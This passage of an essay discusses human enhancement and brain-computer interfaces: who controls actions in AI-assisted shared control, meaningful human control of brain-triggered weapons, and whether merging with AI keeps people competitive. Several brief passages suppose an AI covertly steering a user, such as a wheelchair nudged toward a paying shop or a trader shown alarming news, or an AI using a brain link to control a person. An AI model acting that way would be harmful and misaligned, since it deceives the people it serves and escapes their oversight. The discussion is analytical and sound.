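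For example, a woman might play chess with her brother every week. A better memory would improve her game, and perhaps his too if he liked a challenge. But if she could see every possible continuation at a glance, she would have nothing left to work out, and she might find his conversation just as predictable. They would still be siblings, but they would lose much of what they did together.

Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), describes this as a matter of degree. Agar thinks that, from a human point of view, improvements in ability can become less valuable once they go far enough. He thinks the view that a larger improvement is always worth more leaves out this human point of view. He also asks why people should care about superhuman feats at all. A marathon spectator can imagine running the race faster than she does now, but she has much less connection to a runner with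 engineered legs who finishes in twenty minutes.

This avoids the sorites, because Agar does not need to find the step at which a person's humanity ends. He can say that the losses grow gradually and eventually outweigh the gains. But his argument is then mostly about whether radical enhancement would be good for people, and somebody can lose much of what is valuable in human life and still be human, as a hermit does by giving up family, property and most conversation. Agar could reply that the hermit still understands what he has given up, while a radically enhanced person might not. That difference would matter if such people governed others, but kings have also governed people whose lives they barely understood.

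### Fukuyama's shared nature and Bostrom's reply

Fukuyama's argument is more directly political. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than environment. He thinks equal rights depend on it. People differ in wealth, talent and skin colour, but he argues that they share an essential quality, which he calls "Factor X". He thinks it comes from reason, language, emotion and other traits together, not from any one of them. He fears that if some people altered that combination, the reason for treating everyone as equals would disappear.

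The fear is reasonable, but Fukuyama's definition of human nature makes a poor boundary, because what is typical of a species depends on what most of its members are like. If nearly everyone inherited enhanced genes over three centuries, enhanced minds would become typical, and human nature, by his definition, would have changed. To avoid this, he would have to fix the standard at some date, such as 2002, and explain why that date mattered.

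Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) distinguishes dignity as moral status, a right to basic respect that nobody can lose, from dignity as excellence or worthiness, which people have in different amounts. Bostrom argues that posthumans could have both. He also rejects the idea that giving them moral status would leave less for everyone else. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and he sees no reason why including posthumans should exclude anyone.

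Bostrom adds that modern people might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. They read, live in cities and know that stars are clouds of gas, yet they have not lost their dignity as a result.

His list also includes buying food in shops, driving cars and filing taxes. Most of these changes came from culture and tools, so the comparison is less helpful than it looks. A hunter-gatherer's baby adopted today would probably grow up to file taxes like everyone else, but a baby without enhanced genes might never catch up with radically enhanced classmates, even with excellent teaching.

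The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* makes a related complaint about one of his later essays. It accepts his remark that a particular enhancement may or may not increase dignity, but objects that he then jumps to an imagined posthuman world without addressing the warnings of Aurel Kolnai, the philosopher whose account of dignity he draws on.

Bostrom refutes the claim that posthumans must lack dignity. But he calls these beings posthuman, and his argument does not require them to be human. Someone could accept everything in his paper and still say that humanity had lost power to a new kind of being that deserved respect.

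### What if enhanced people could not have children with others?

Species membership might offer a firmer boundary. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of populations that can interbreed but are reproductively isolated from other groups. Embryo selection would not create a new species by this definition, because it only chooses among combinations of the parents' genes. Larger changes might create one. If engineers put new genes on an extra pair of chromosomes, an enhanced person's children with an unenhanced partner might be infertile, as mules usually are. D'Agostino (2026) describes the species-level effects of embryo editing as unclear in *Optimized Offspring*.

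Even the reproductive boundary between species can be gradual. *Ensatina* salamanders live in a ring around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations can interbreed around most of the ring, but they rarely do where its two ends meet. Enhanced people could form a similar chain over time, with each generation able to have children with the one before but not with people from many generations earlier.

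A reproductive barrier between enhanced and unmodified people matters mainly if it affects who holds power. In one hypothetical society, enhanced people can have children with anyone but make all of society's decisions. In another, they can have children only with each other, but they vote in the same elections as everyone else and hold no more than their proportional share of offices. Unmodified people have far more power in the second society, even though a biologist might count two species there. Infertile people and people past childbearing age already hold high office, and few would say this means humanity is losing control.

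A barrier could still help one group keep power. Early Roman law banned marriage between patricians, the hereditary upper class, and plebeians, the rest of the citizens. The plebeians won the right to intermarry in 445 BC. A biological barrier would also keep families apart, but no assembly could repeal it. After a few generations, hardly anyone in the ruling group would have an unenhanced cousin.

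In a passage that Bostrom quotes, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predict that a posthuman species might see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first. Bostrom replies that enhanced people would probably not form a separate species. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications that overlaps with the unenhanced population. He also points out that the tallest 90% of people could already band together and kill the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions help to prevent this.

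The continuum is plausible if people choose their enhancements separately, but less so if companies sell them in expensive packages. Height is also an easy case because being tall doesn't help anyone change the laws, whereas radically enhanced people might be much better than others at running the institutions that Bostrom relies on. He separately considers an extreme case in which a single being or a small group could take over the planet, and says that whoever created such a being would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations.

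### How enhancement fares under the four criteria

Moderate enhancement gives little reason to doubt that someone is human under any of the criteria. Someone with a slightly better memory still belongs to *Homo sapiens*, still has human parents and can still respond to moral reasons. There is also no particular reason to think her values have changed. If people like her ran the world, it would be strange to say humans had lost control of it.

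Radical enhancement is harder to judge. The species criterion is an odd way to decide whether humans are in control, because the method of enhancement could matter more than the result. A person who became vastly more intelligent through drugs would still count as human, while someone with a much smaller gain might not if it came from chromosomes that made her part of a new species.

The descent criterion would include both of them, and so would the capacity criterion if its standard didn't change. But radically enhanced people might come to treat their own abilities as the minimum, which could exclude unmodified people. Bostrom thinks a worry like this motivates Fukuyama's argument.

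Under the value criterion, the answer depends on what radically enhanced people would care about. Agar gives a reason to think they would lose interest in some of what matters to people now, but there is no direct evidence because no such person exists yet.

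## When a brain is joined to an AI, who makes the decision?

A judge with an enhanced memory still reaches her own verdicts. The merged trader from earlier is harder to classify, because she decides to sell while an AI system linked to her brain picks the price and the moment. If the sale goes badly, it is unclear whether the bad decision was hers. Nobody has a device like that yet, but people with paralysis already use brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) that share control with software, and the engineers who build them have had to choose how much control the software gets.

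### From a brain signal to an action

A BCI first records brain activity. An electroencephalography (EEG) cap picks up electrical signals through the skull and scalp without surgery, but these signals are weak and noisy. Electrodes inside the skull can pick up stronger signals, though *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* notes that they bring the risks of surgery.

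Next, software decodes the brain activity. It learns which patterns go with which attempted movements, usually from sessions in which the person tries to move on cue. For example, when a paralysed man tries to move his left leg, the decoder might move a cursor to the left. A speech decoder estimates the sounds a person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words.

Some systems also predict what the person is trying to achieve. If someone steers a robotic hand towards the only cup on a table, an AI with a camera can infer that they want a drink and guide the grasp. Prediction and decoding overlap, because a language model that picks the most likely sentence is also guessing what the person means.

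The device then acts, and the person sees or hears the result and adjusts. If a cursor drifts right, the user tries to bring it back. The software may also update its decoder from the latest signals, so the person and the machine adapt to each other.

A BCI can also write to the brain. *Neural interfaces* describes how small electrical currents in the cortex can produce artificial sensations, such as touch, or artificial movements. A sense of touch would help someone control a robotic hand. An artificial movement is more troubling, because a person's arm could move without them deciding to move it. Nobody knows how to write a belief or a decision into a brain.

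### What implants do for patients in late 2026

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and his speech is very hard to understand. In 2023 a surgeon implanted 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that coordinates speech. According to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026), he used the brain-computer interface at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced more than 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. In controlled tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got over 99% of words right.

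Accuracy was lower in daily life. Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct, but he explains in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) that he counted a sentence as mostly correct if about two thirds of it was right. He also noticed that very short sentences came out worst, because the decoder works better with more context. About a year after the operation, the researchers began feeding his recent sentences into the language model to help it choose between candidates. The system's accuracy therefore comes partly from predicting what he is likely to say, which presumably helps least when he wants to say something surprising.

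Other patients use different methods. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two people who typed at up to 22 words a minute. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone, in words she chose herself. In October it opened recruitment for its trial to people across the United States.

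Neuralink reports more than 30 participants so far. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start what the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted BCI. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant itself.

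These devices restore abilities that most people already have. Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, uses his to move a cursor. The implant picks up the movements he intends and sends them to a computer. When he plays chess with it, he still has to think of the moves. Vance therefore exaggerates in *The Merge* by describing Arbaugh as the closest thing to a cyborg and writing of AI "fused right into his brain".

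### The copilot study

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles gave an AI system a larger role in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024). They tested two AI "copilots" with four people who wore EEG caps, three with no impairment and one man paralysed from the waist down. The decoder recognised four states. The paralysed man moved a cursor left, right or up by trying to move his left leg, right leg or both legs, and moved it down by keeping still.

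In one task, the participants moved the cursor to one of eight small targets and held it there for half a second. The copilot had no information about which target was correct. It estimated a probability for each one from the cursor's path and the decoded signals, then pulled the cursor towards the more likely targets. The researchers had trained it on simulated signals, rewarding it for movement towards the right goal. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute with the copilot as without it, and the other participants hit 2.1 times as many.

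The 2024 version of the paper shows that the gain came after the cursor reached the target. The copilot made no significant difference to how long people took to first touch the target, but the median time they then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. So people still brought the cursor to the target much as before, and the AI did nearly all of the fine positioning.

In the other task, participants used a robotic arm to move coloured blocks onto crosses. A camera system located the blocks and crosses, and the arm automatically picked up a block when it came within 2.54 cm of one and put it down when it came within the same distance of a cross. The participant still chose which block to approach and where to take it. The paralysed man moved four blocks in a set order in about six and a half minutes with the AI and could not do the task without it, according to UCLA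 Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). 93% of his blocks ended up on the right cross.

The results were less impressive in a simpler test with one block at a time. According to the supplement to the published version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the paralysed participant succeeded in 0 of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants went from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63 in 80. Two more people with paraplegia were tested for a day, but the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. This is good evidence that a copilot can help, but it comes from only one paralysed person.

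The copilot sometimes made mistakes. In some early trials, the arm also scored each nearby block or cross using the direction of the man's signal, and acted only on the one with the highest score. Once it picked up the wrong block, and twice it failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached. Lee and colleagues warn that sharing control with a copilot throughout a task may reduce users' autonomy, frustrate them and even make them perform worse.

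### How a person and an AI can share one movement

**Shared control** is an arrangement in which a person's signal and an AI's prediction jointly determine one action. Engineers often combine the two with a weighted average:

u = αh + (1 − α)a

Here *h* is the person's signal, *a* is the AI's prediction, *u* is what the device does, and α is the weight given to the person's signal, from 0 to 1. The AI adds nothing when α is 1, and the person's signal has no direct effect when α is 0.

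Suppose someone steers a wheelchair 10° to the left while the AI steers 20° to the right, and α is 0.3. The person contributes 3° left and the AI contributes 14° right, so the wheelchair turns 11° right. At an α of two thirds, the contributions cancel out and the wheelchair goes straight. If both were steering around a tree straight ahead, the wheelchair would hit it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the general point that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe.

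Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, used this formula with two people who had brain implants and controlled a robotic arm. Their software recalculated α continually with a formula that, with the letters changed to avoid confusion, is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(1 − I) + o))

where *I* is the software's confidence about what the person wants, and *k* and *o* are constants that the engineers choose. For example, if *k* is 10 and *o* is 5, α is 0.99 when confidence is 0, 0.5 when confidence is 0.5, and less than 0.01 when confidence is 1. So the more confident the software is, the less weight the person gets. In these experiments "confidence" simply meant how far the robotic hand had progressed towards an object, so reaching past a cup could look like wanting it.

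The person does not usually set α. In other systems, too, the software calculates it from a rule the designers wrote. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes that users often lose authority over the movement when the prediction is confident. Some designers have protected the person's control. Muelling and colleagues set a minimum α for each user and raised α when the person and the AI disagreed sharply, so that the person could break away. *BlenDAgger* (2026) also gives the person more weight when they push harder on the controls. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), the robot's weight never exceeds 0.8, because earlier studies found that users prefer to keep some control.

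### Why α does not measure control

The AI's prediction depends partly on the person, so α is not the person's share of the decision, and a value of 0.3 does not mean the decision was 30% human.

Suppose the wheelchair user wants to go 20° right, but a noisy decoder misreads her signal as 10° left. The AI, which has watched her route, correctly predicts 20° right. With α at 0.3, the wheelchair turns 11° right, which is 9° off. With α at 1 it would be 30° off, and with α at 0 it would go exactly where she wants. In this case, giving her signal less weight serves her better. But if she really did want to go 10° left, the same 11° right turn would be 21° off, and the AI would have overruled her. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show whether the AI has corrected a decoding error or overruled her.

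A better measure would be how much the outcome changes when the person changes her mind. If a one-degree change in her signal shifts the AI's prediction by *s* degrees, the wheelchair's direction shifts by α + (1 − α)*s* degrees. With α at 0.3 and an AI that follows her signal closely (*s* = 0.9), the direction shifts by 0.93 degrees. With α at 0.8 and an AI that ignores her signal (*s* = 0), it shifts by 0.8 degrees, so the device with the lower α responds to her more.

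Even this is incomplete, because an AI could follow every change of direction and still steer the wheelchair a few degrees towards a shop that had paid for the service.

The formula also leaves out the decoding that happens before the blending. The signal *h* is already a decoder's estimate of what somebody meant, so a machine contributes to the result even when α is 1. The formula also describes one movement at a time, not the choice of where to go. A BCI user might steer a robot directly or just tell it to fetch a glass of water. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* covers this range, and according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, giving the robots more autonomy reduced users' workload while preserving accuracy. A person who says "fetch the water" controls none of the robot's movements but has still decided what happens, as a taxi passenger decides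 where to go.

*Brain–Computer Interfaces for Human Augmentation* describes a proposal by Marc Cavazza that goes much further. An AI would do the main computation while a BCI measured differences in activity between the two sides of the front of the brain. The system would turn these differences into weights that guide the AI's search for a solution. The person would influence the result, but it is hard to say what part of the decision would be theirs.

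### Could the AI be part of the person's mind?

One way to avoid dividing the decision between the person and the AI is to deny that they are separate. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the head. In their best-known example, Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers the address and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They argue that when something outside the head does a job people would readily call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking.

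They count a tool as part of the mind only if it meets certain conditions. Otto always has the notebook with him, can use it easily, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted the information in the past, though they are less sure that this is necessary. A brain-linked AI could meet the first three conditions better than a notebook, because it would always be present and its answers might arrive like memories. The trader could then say that she picked the price herself, using a part of her mind that runs on a chip.

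This argument is serious, but it is easier to make for the notebook than for the AI. Otto wrote his notebook, and it does nothing until he reads it. A trading AI produces conclusions that the trader has never considered, so they fail the condition that she has accepted them in the past, and the AI may act before she knows what they are. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two critics of Clark and Chalmers, also object that being closely connected to a mind does not make something part of it.

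Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, people don't control everything in their own minds. A man with an obsessive fear of germs may wash his hands forty times a day while wishing he could stop, although the fear is entirely his own. If the trader's AI were part of her mind, she might have no more control over it than he has over his obsession. The extended mind thesis might settle whose mind made the sale, but it would not show that she controlled the sale.

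### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons have produced a more useful idea, **meaningful human control**. People who use the term want to rule out arrangements in which a human is present but makes no real difference, such as an officer who presses "approve" every time a light comes on. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018:

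- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Tracking explains why a low α can be harmless. If the wheelchair turns because its user wants to see a friend, and would have turned the other way if the friend had moved, then it tracks her reasons, however little weight the formula gives her input.

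Tracing is easier to satisfy than it might seem, because the responsible person need not be the user. An engineer in another country might understand the trader's AI perfectly and accept responsibility for what it does, while the trader has no idea how it works. The engineer would then satisfy the tracing condition and the trader would not, even though it is the trader's brain that is joined to the AI. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that one has to ask who has control.

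### A weapon fired by a brain reaction

In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) applies the idea of meaningful human control to brain-controlled weapons. She describes two hypothetical systems, each connecting a soldier's implant to an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In Mode A, the soldier looks through the vehicle's camera, chooses a target and fires by imagining pressing a button. In Mode B, he watches a rapid series of images. His brain reacts to a target about a quarter to half a second after it appears, and that reaction fires the gun before he is aware of seeing it.

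International law requires states that have joined the relevant treaty to review whether new weapons are lawful. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Koecke concludes that Mode A is lawful because the soldier can look again and hesitate. In an example she takes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a man without a uniform fires a rifle near some soldiers. He looks like an attacker, but he has shot a wolf that took one of his goats. In Mode B, the soldier's brain might react to the rifle and kill the man before the soldier had considered other reasons for the shot.

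Koecke relies on a test that the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik drew from the literature on autonomous weapons, rather than on the tracking and tracing conditions. The soldier must understand the situation and the weapon, must be able to choose whether to use it, and must be able to supervise and abort an attack. A soldier in Mode B could meet most of these requirements, because he could train with the system, learn when his brain makes mistakes, and switch the system off at any time. But he could not veto a particular shot, because the signal that fires the gun comes before he is aware of the target. Koecke therefore concludes that Mode B is unlawful.

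One could object that soldiers often shoot without much reflection, so careful testing should be enough. In one experiment Koecke cites, participants had to pick out armed people and spare unarmed ones by brain reaction, and the median error rate was between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up. Better systems might reduce that. Koecke replies that armies must take every feasible precaution to protect civilians, and that letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious one. She also rejects the argument that war has become too fast for this. She says a ban would slow both sides equally, and an army can't use the speed of its own weapons as an excuse.

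Koecke's reply about speed is the weaker part of her argument because it assumes that the enemy would obey the ban. She also accepts that other lawyers might allow the weapon and restrict only how armies use it. But her main point holds despite both problems. Mode B is the opposite of the helpful wheelchair. The system doesn't weigh an AI prediction against the soldier's brain signal, so α is effectively 1, yet he doesn't decide to fire.

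Mode B would probably fail the tracking condition too. The brain reacts to the sight of a rifle, but the soldier's reasons for sparing a goatherd have no chance to affect that reaction.

### People can feel in control when they are not

The feeling that an action was your own, which psychologists call the **sense of agency**, is not very reliable, so people can't always say correctly whether an action was theirs. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, pairs of people moved a pointer together over a board of small pictures. One person in each pair was secretly working for the researchers and sometimes forced the pointer to stop at a particular picture. The other person was more likely to feel that they had intended the stop if they had heard the picture's name just beforehand.

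A copilot could have a similar effect. Someone who thinks of a target and sees the cursor land on it may feel that they moved it there, even if the AI did most of the steering. Nathan Evans and colleagues reported in 2015 that visual feedback dominated people's sense of agency over actions they made through a brain-machine interface.

Evidence from patients is more mixed. The two implant users Muelling and colleagues studied found tasks easier with assistance, but people often dislike help that takes over. A robot that wrongly predicts what its user wants is especially confusing, since the user usually cannot see the prediction. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) explores displays that draw a box around the object the robot predicts the user wants, or around all the candidates with a confidence score for each. Such displays at least let people check their feelings against the robot's predictions.

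### Telling augmentation from displacement

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that adds to what people can do from AI that displaces their influence. The issue here is whether a merged person's actions are still hers, not whether merging keeps humans competitive. The cases so far suggest four practical tests: whether she can refuse a particular action, notice when the AI gets something wrong, reverse the error, and still judge for herself if she disconnects.

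| | Refuse | Notice | Reverse | Judge after disconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's speech implant | Yes, he can turn off speech detection | Yes, the words appear on a screen | Partly, with a correction menu | Yes |
| Robotic arm copilot | Yes, by steering away in time | Yes, the wrong block is easy to see | Yes, by putting the block back | Yes |
| Koecke's Mode B | No | Only after the gun fires | No | Yes |
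| The trader's AI | Only if it waits for her | Only if she can check the trade | Perhaps, at a cost | Uncertain after years of use |

A person has to be able to refuse individual actions. The soldier in Mode B can leave the system at any time, but he may not realize he should have left until somebody is dead. Being able to refuse is also worth little if a person never does. The person in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* who merely approves an assistant's plans could reject any of them, but still has less and less influence over the direction of their life. One could check for this by inserting proposals that conflict with the person's stated aims and counting how many they approve. But waiting for a person's answer takes time, so anyone competing with faster systems would be tempted to remove the option to refuse.

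An AI's influence on what somebody wants is much harder to notice than a blue block in the wrong place. If the trader's AI showed her mostly alarming news, she might decide to sell and find nothing wrong with the trade, because the AI did exactly what she asked. To detect this, she would need to compare her choices with something the AI had not shaped, such as her earlier notes, a friend's advice, or a week spent without it.

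Whether a user can reverse what the AI does depends on the action as well as the device. With a sentence on a screen, the user has time to make corrections. When Harrell opened the correction menu, he could nearly always fix a word or two, but he estimated that he got the whole sentence right only 30% to 40% of the time. The remaining errors are tolerable in a chat with friends but would matter more in a will. People might reasonably accept a fast AI for actions they can undo and insist on a slower one for the rest.

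The test of disconnection is the most contentious, and it should not count ordinary dependence as displacement. Without his implant, Harrell loses his best way of talking, but he still knows what he wants to say as well as ever. Someone who had let an AI weigh evidence for them for ten years might lose more. A 2025 study of Polish doctors suggests how this could happen without a brain device. After their clinics introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

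A supporter of the extended mind would say that the test is unfair. Anyone would judge badly after losing part of their brain, and nobody concludes that the missing part had been controlling them. If the AI is part of the trader's mind, disconnecting her is an injury and doesn't show who was in charge. This is a good objection to requiring that she judge as well without the AI as with it, but a weaker one to requiring that she judge about as well without it as she did before she was connected. A trader who met that lower standard would have gained abilities without losing the ones she had before. The standard wouldn't work for someone connected since childhood, who would have no earlier adult judgement to compare.

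None of these tests is enough alone, but the abilities to refuse and to notice seem the most important. If a person could have refused an action, and understood it well enough to know whether she wanted to, the action is hers in much the same way as one she carries out with a good assistant. This also suggests a rough correction to the invented tally of power, which credited merged humans with all of their influence. They would deserve that credit only for decisions that passed these tests.

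### Who owns and updates the AI

A person's own judgement can change through argument, experience or illness. The AI part of a merged person could also change because a company released a software update.

The supplement on Harrell lists updates to his system. The researchers improved his decoder, let him replace single words, and added a filter for bad language and a privacy mode that stops the system from saving data. Harrell welcomed the improvements and asked for at least one change. But the filter illustrates the power involved in such changes, since someone other than the speaker had to decide which words it would catch. The researchers knew Harrell and wanted him to be able to speak. A company with a million customers would have less reason to care what any one of them wanted to say.

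Commercial systems are starting to raise these questions. Shryock (2026), in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*, reports that patients in the company's trial may connect their own phones and laptops without separate approval for each one. This is convenient, but the connection goes through the company's own system, Convey, which makes the company hard to avoid.

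If a firm could change the AI of every trader it had connected, it could alter thousands of decisions overnight. Every trader might still pass the test of disconnection, and a human executive would have ordered the change, so humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense. But if the firm had no legitimate authority to make the change, it would dominate the traders. To guard against this, a merged person would need to be able to refuse updates as well as actions, see what an update had changed, and go back to the old version.

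She would also need some assurance that the device would keep working. In 2010 an Australian woman, Rita Leggett, received an experimental implant that monitored her brain and warned her when an epileptic seizure was likely, so she could take medicine in time. She came to feel that it was part of her. Then the company that made it, NeuroVista, ran out of money. She and her husband tried to buy the device but could not, and surgeons removed it.

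## Would merging keep people competitive with AI?

Rita Leggett's implant treated an illness, but people who want to merge healthy brains with AI usually want this because they expect humans to be unable to compete with it otherwise. If merging could prevent that, it would be a strong answer to claims of disempowerment, and it might justify the risk of depending on a company's device.

### The case for merging

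Elon Musk says that people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow, and that Neuralink's long-term purpose is a connection fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). He also expects people to stop feeling that the AI is separate from them. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the blogger niplav, quotes Tim Urban's explanation that nobody says "my limbic system is hungry", and that Musk thinks a person whose AI solved a problem would likewise feel that she had solved it herself.

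Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is more concerned with conflict. In his 2017 essay "The Merge", he argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant, so people and AI should become one team whose members care about everyone's wellbeing. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He used the word for anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. This is an odd example for a supporter to choose, since he also said he found them hard to resist.

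Altman has since sounded more cautious. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that he wrote in 2025 that the merge "happens slowly", and in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres does not believe the reassurance, but someone who expected merging to work could sincerely hold both views.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, made a third argument in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He expects somebody to build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people unless a world government stops every small group from trying, and he fears such a government too. People working with their hands could not keep up with that AI, so he wants to connect people and machines much more closely. BCIs might cut each exchange between them from seconds to milliseconds. ForkLog reports that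 he hopes for a future with superintelligence in which people are more than pets. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him about the essay for 80,000 Hours in 2024, said he suspected that merging was a vain hope.

Musk's and Buterin's arguments for merging depend on merged people keeping pace with AI. Altman's depends on AI sharing people's aims, which connecting it to a brain does not bring about. Merging might bring people closer to an AI that was already friendly, but it would not make a hostile one friendly. niplav points out that an AI with different goals would have a reason to get rid of a human who could interfere with those goals, and that a connection to her brain might help it take control of her.

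### Who is paying for it

In January 2026 OpenAI joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface (BCI) company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the round at $250 million to $252 million and lists Bain Capital and the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the reported investors.

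OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes BCIs as a more direct way for people to express what they want and a natural way to interact with AI. OpenAI also expects AI to interpret people's intentions from "limited and noisy signals". Some of the extra speed would therefore come from an AI guessing what the user meant, as the copilot did in the cursor experiment.

Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025. Subsense, a much smaller company, has raised $27 million, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). The company wants people to inhale tiny particles that would travel to the brain, where a cap with magnetic coils would use them to read and stimulate neurons. It has experimented on mice so far and plans medical uses before a consumer product. Its new adviser, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, wants to merge the smartphone with the brain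 because he thinks external devices slow people's access to AI.

Another enthusiast, D. Scott Phoenix, told the TED 2026 conference that people would resist implants for a while and then give in because a colleague would get one first, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He may be right, but he is describing competition between people. If an implant makes one lawyer 20% faster, she gains an advantage over lawyers without one. She loses that advantage once they all have implants, and the whole profession may still be far slower than AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes the larger claim that humans will need to fuse with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world. To do that, merged people would have to keep up with AI systems as well as with each other.

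### The brain becomes the slow part

In a 2017 article in The Conversation, the roboticist Michael Milford doubted that merging with AI would keep people competitive with it. He accepted that people might at first help AI with things it did badly, such as decisions that depend on context. But he thought there would be less reason to include people as the technology improved. He expected machines to make medical decisions that no human team could understand, and asked what a human brain would contribute to them.

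An example shows why competition might push people out. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds, 10 for a person's decision and 90 for the machine's work. Engineers then make the machine's part 100 times faster.

| Arrangement | Person | Machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 s | 90 s | 100 s |
| Machine 100 times faster | 10 s | 0.9 s | 10.9 s |
| Implant also makes the person twice as fast | 5 s | 0.9 s | 5.9 s |
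| Implant also makes the person ten times as fast | 1 s | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |
| No person | 0 s | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |

At the start, removing the person would save only 10% of the time. Once the machine is faster, removing her would make the task about 12 times faster, because she still works at the same speed and her share of the total time has risen from 10% to 92%. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law.

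An implant reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even if it made her ten times as fast, a rival using AI alone would finish in about half the time. To come within 10% of that rival, she would have to decide in 0.09 seconds, but even the unconscious reaction that fires the gun in Koecke's Mode B takes at least a quarter of a second. niplav adds that if an implant doubles a person's speed, the gain disappears as soon as AI doubles its own.

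A slow person may still save time overall by preventing mistakes that take long to repair. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in one task in 100, each error takes 2,000 seconds to repair, and the person catches all of them but adds 10 seconds to every task. She saves an average of 20 seconds of repairs per task, so a sensible firm keeps her. If the error rate falls to one in 1,000, she saves only 2 seconds per task and still adds 10. Milford's argument therefore requires AI to become more reliable as well as faster.

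### How fast can a person decide?

Musk's plan assumes that people think much faster than they can type or speak, but Zheng and Meister argue that they do not. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

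The rate stays near 10 bits a second even when the task doesn't involve the hands. One competitor who set a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. Other tasks in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough figure. But these differences are small compared with the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses gather.

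Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Today's devices are slower. Casey Harrell's 56 words a minute come to less than 5 bits a second by the method they use for the typist. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed about 5 to 6 bits a second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with the BCI.

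If Zheng and Meister are right, even a perfect connection would not help much in the example. Suppose the person spends 8 of her 10 seconds thinking and 2 typing her answer. An implant that removed the typing would cut the total from 10.9 seconds to 8.9, and AI alone would still be about ten times faster.

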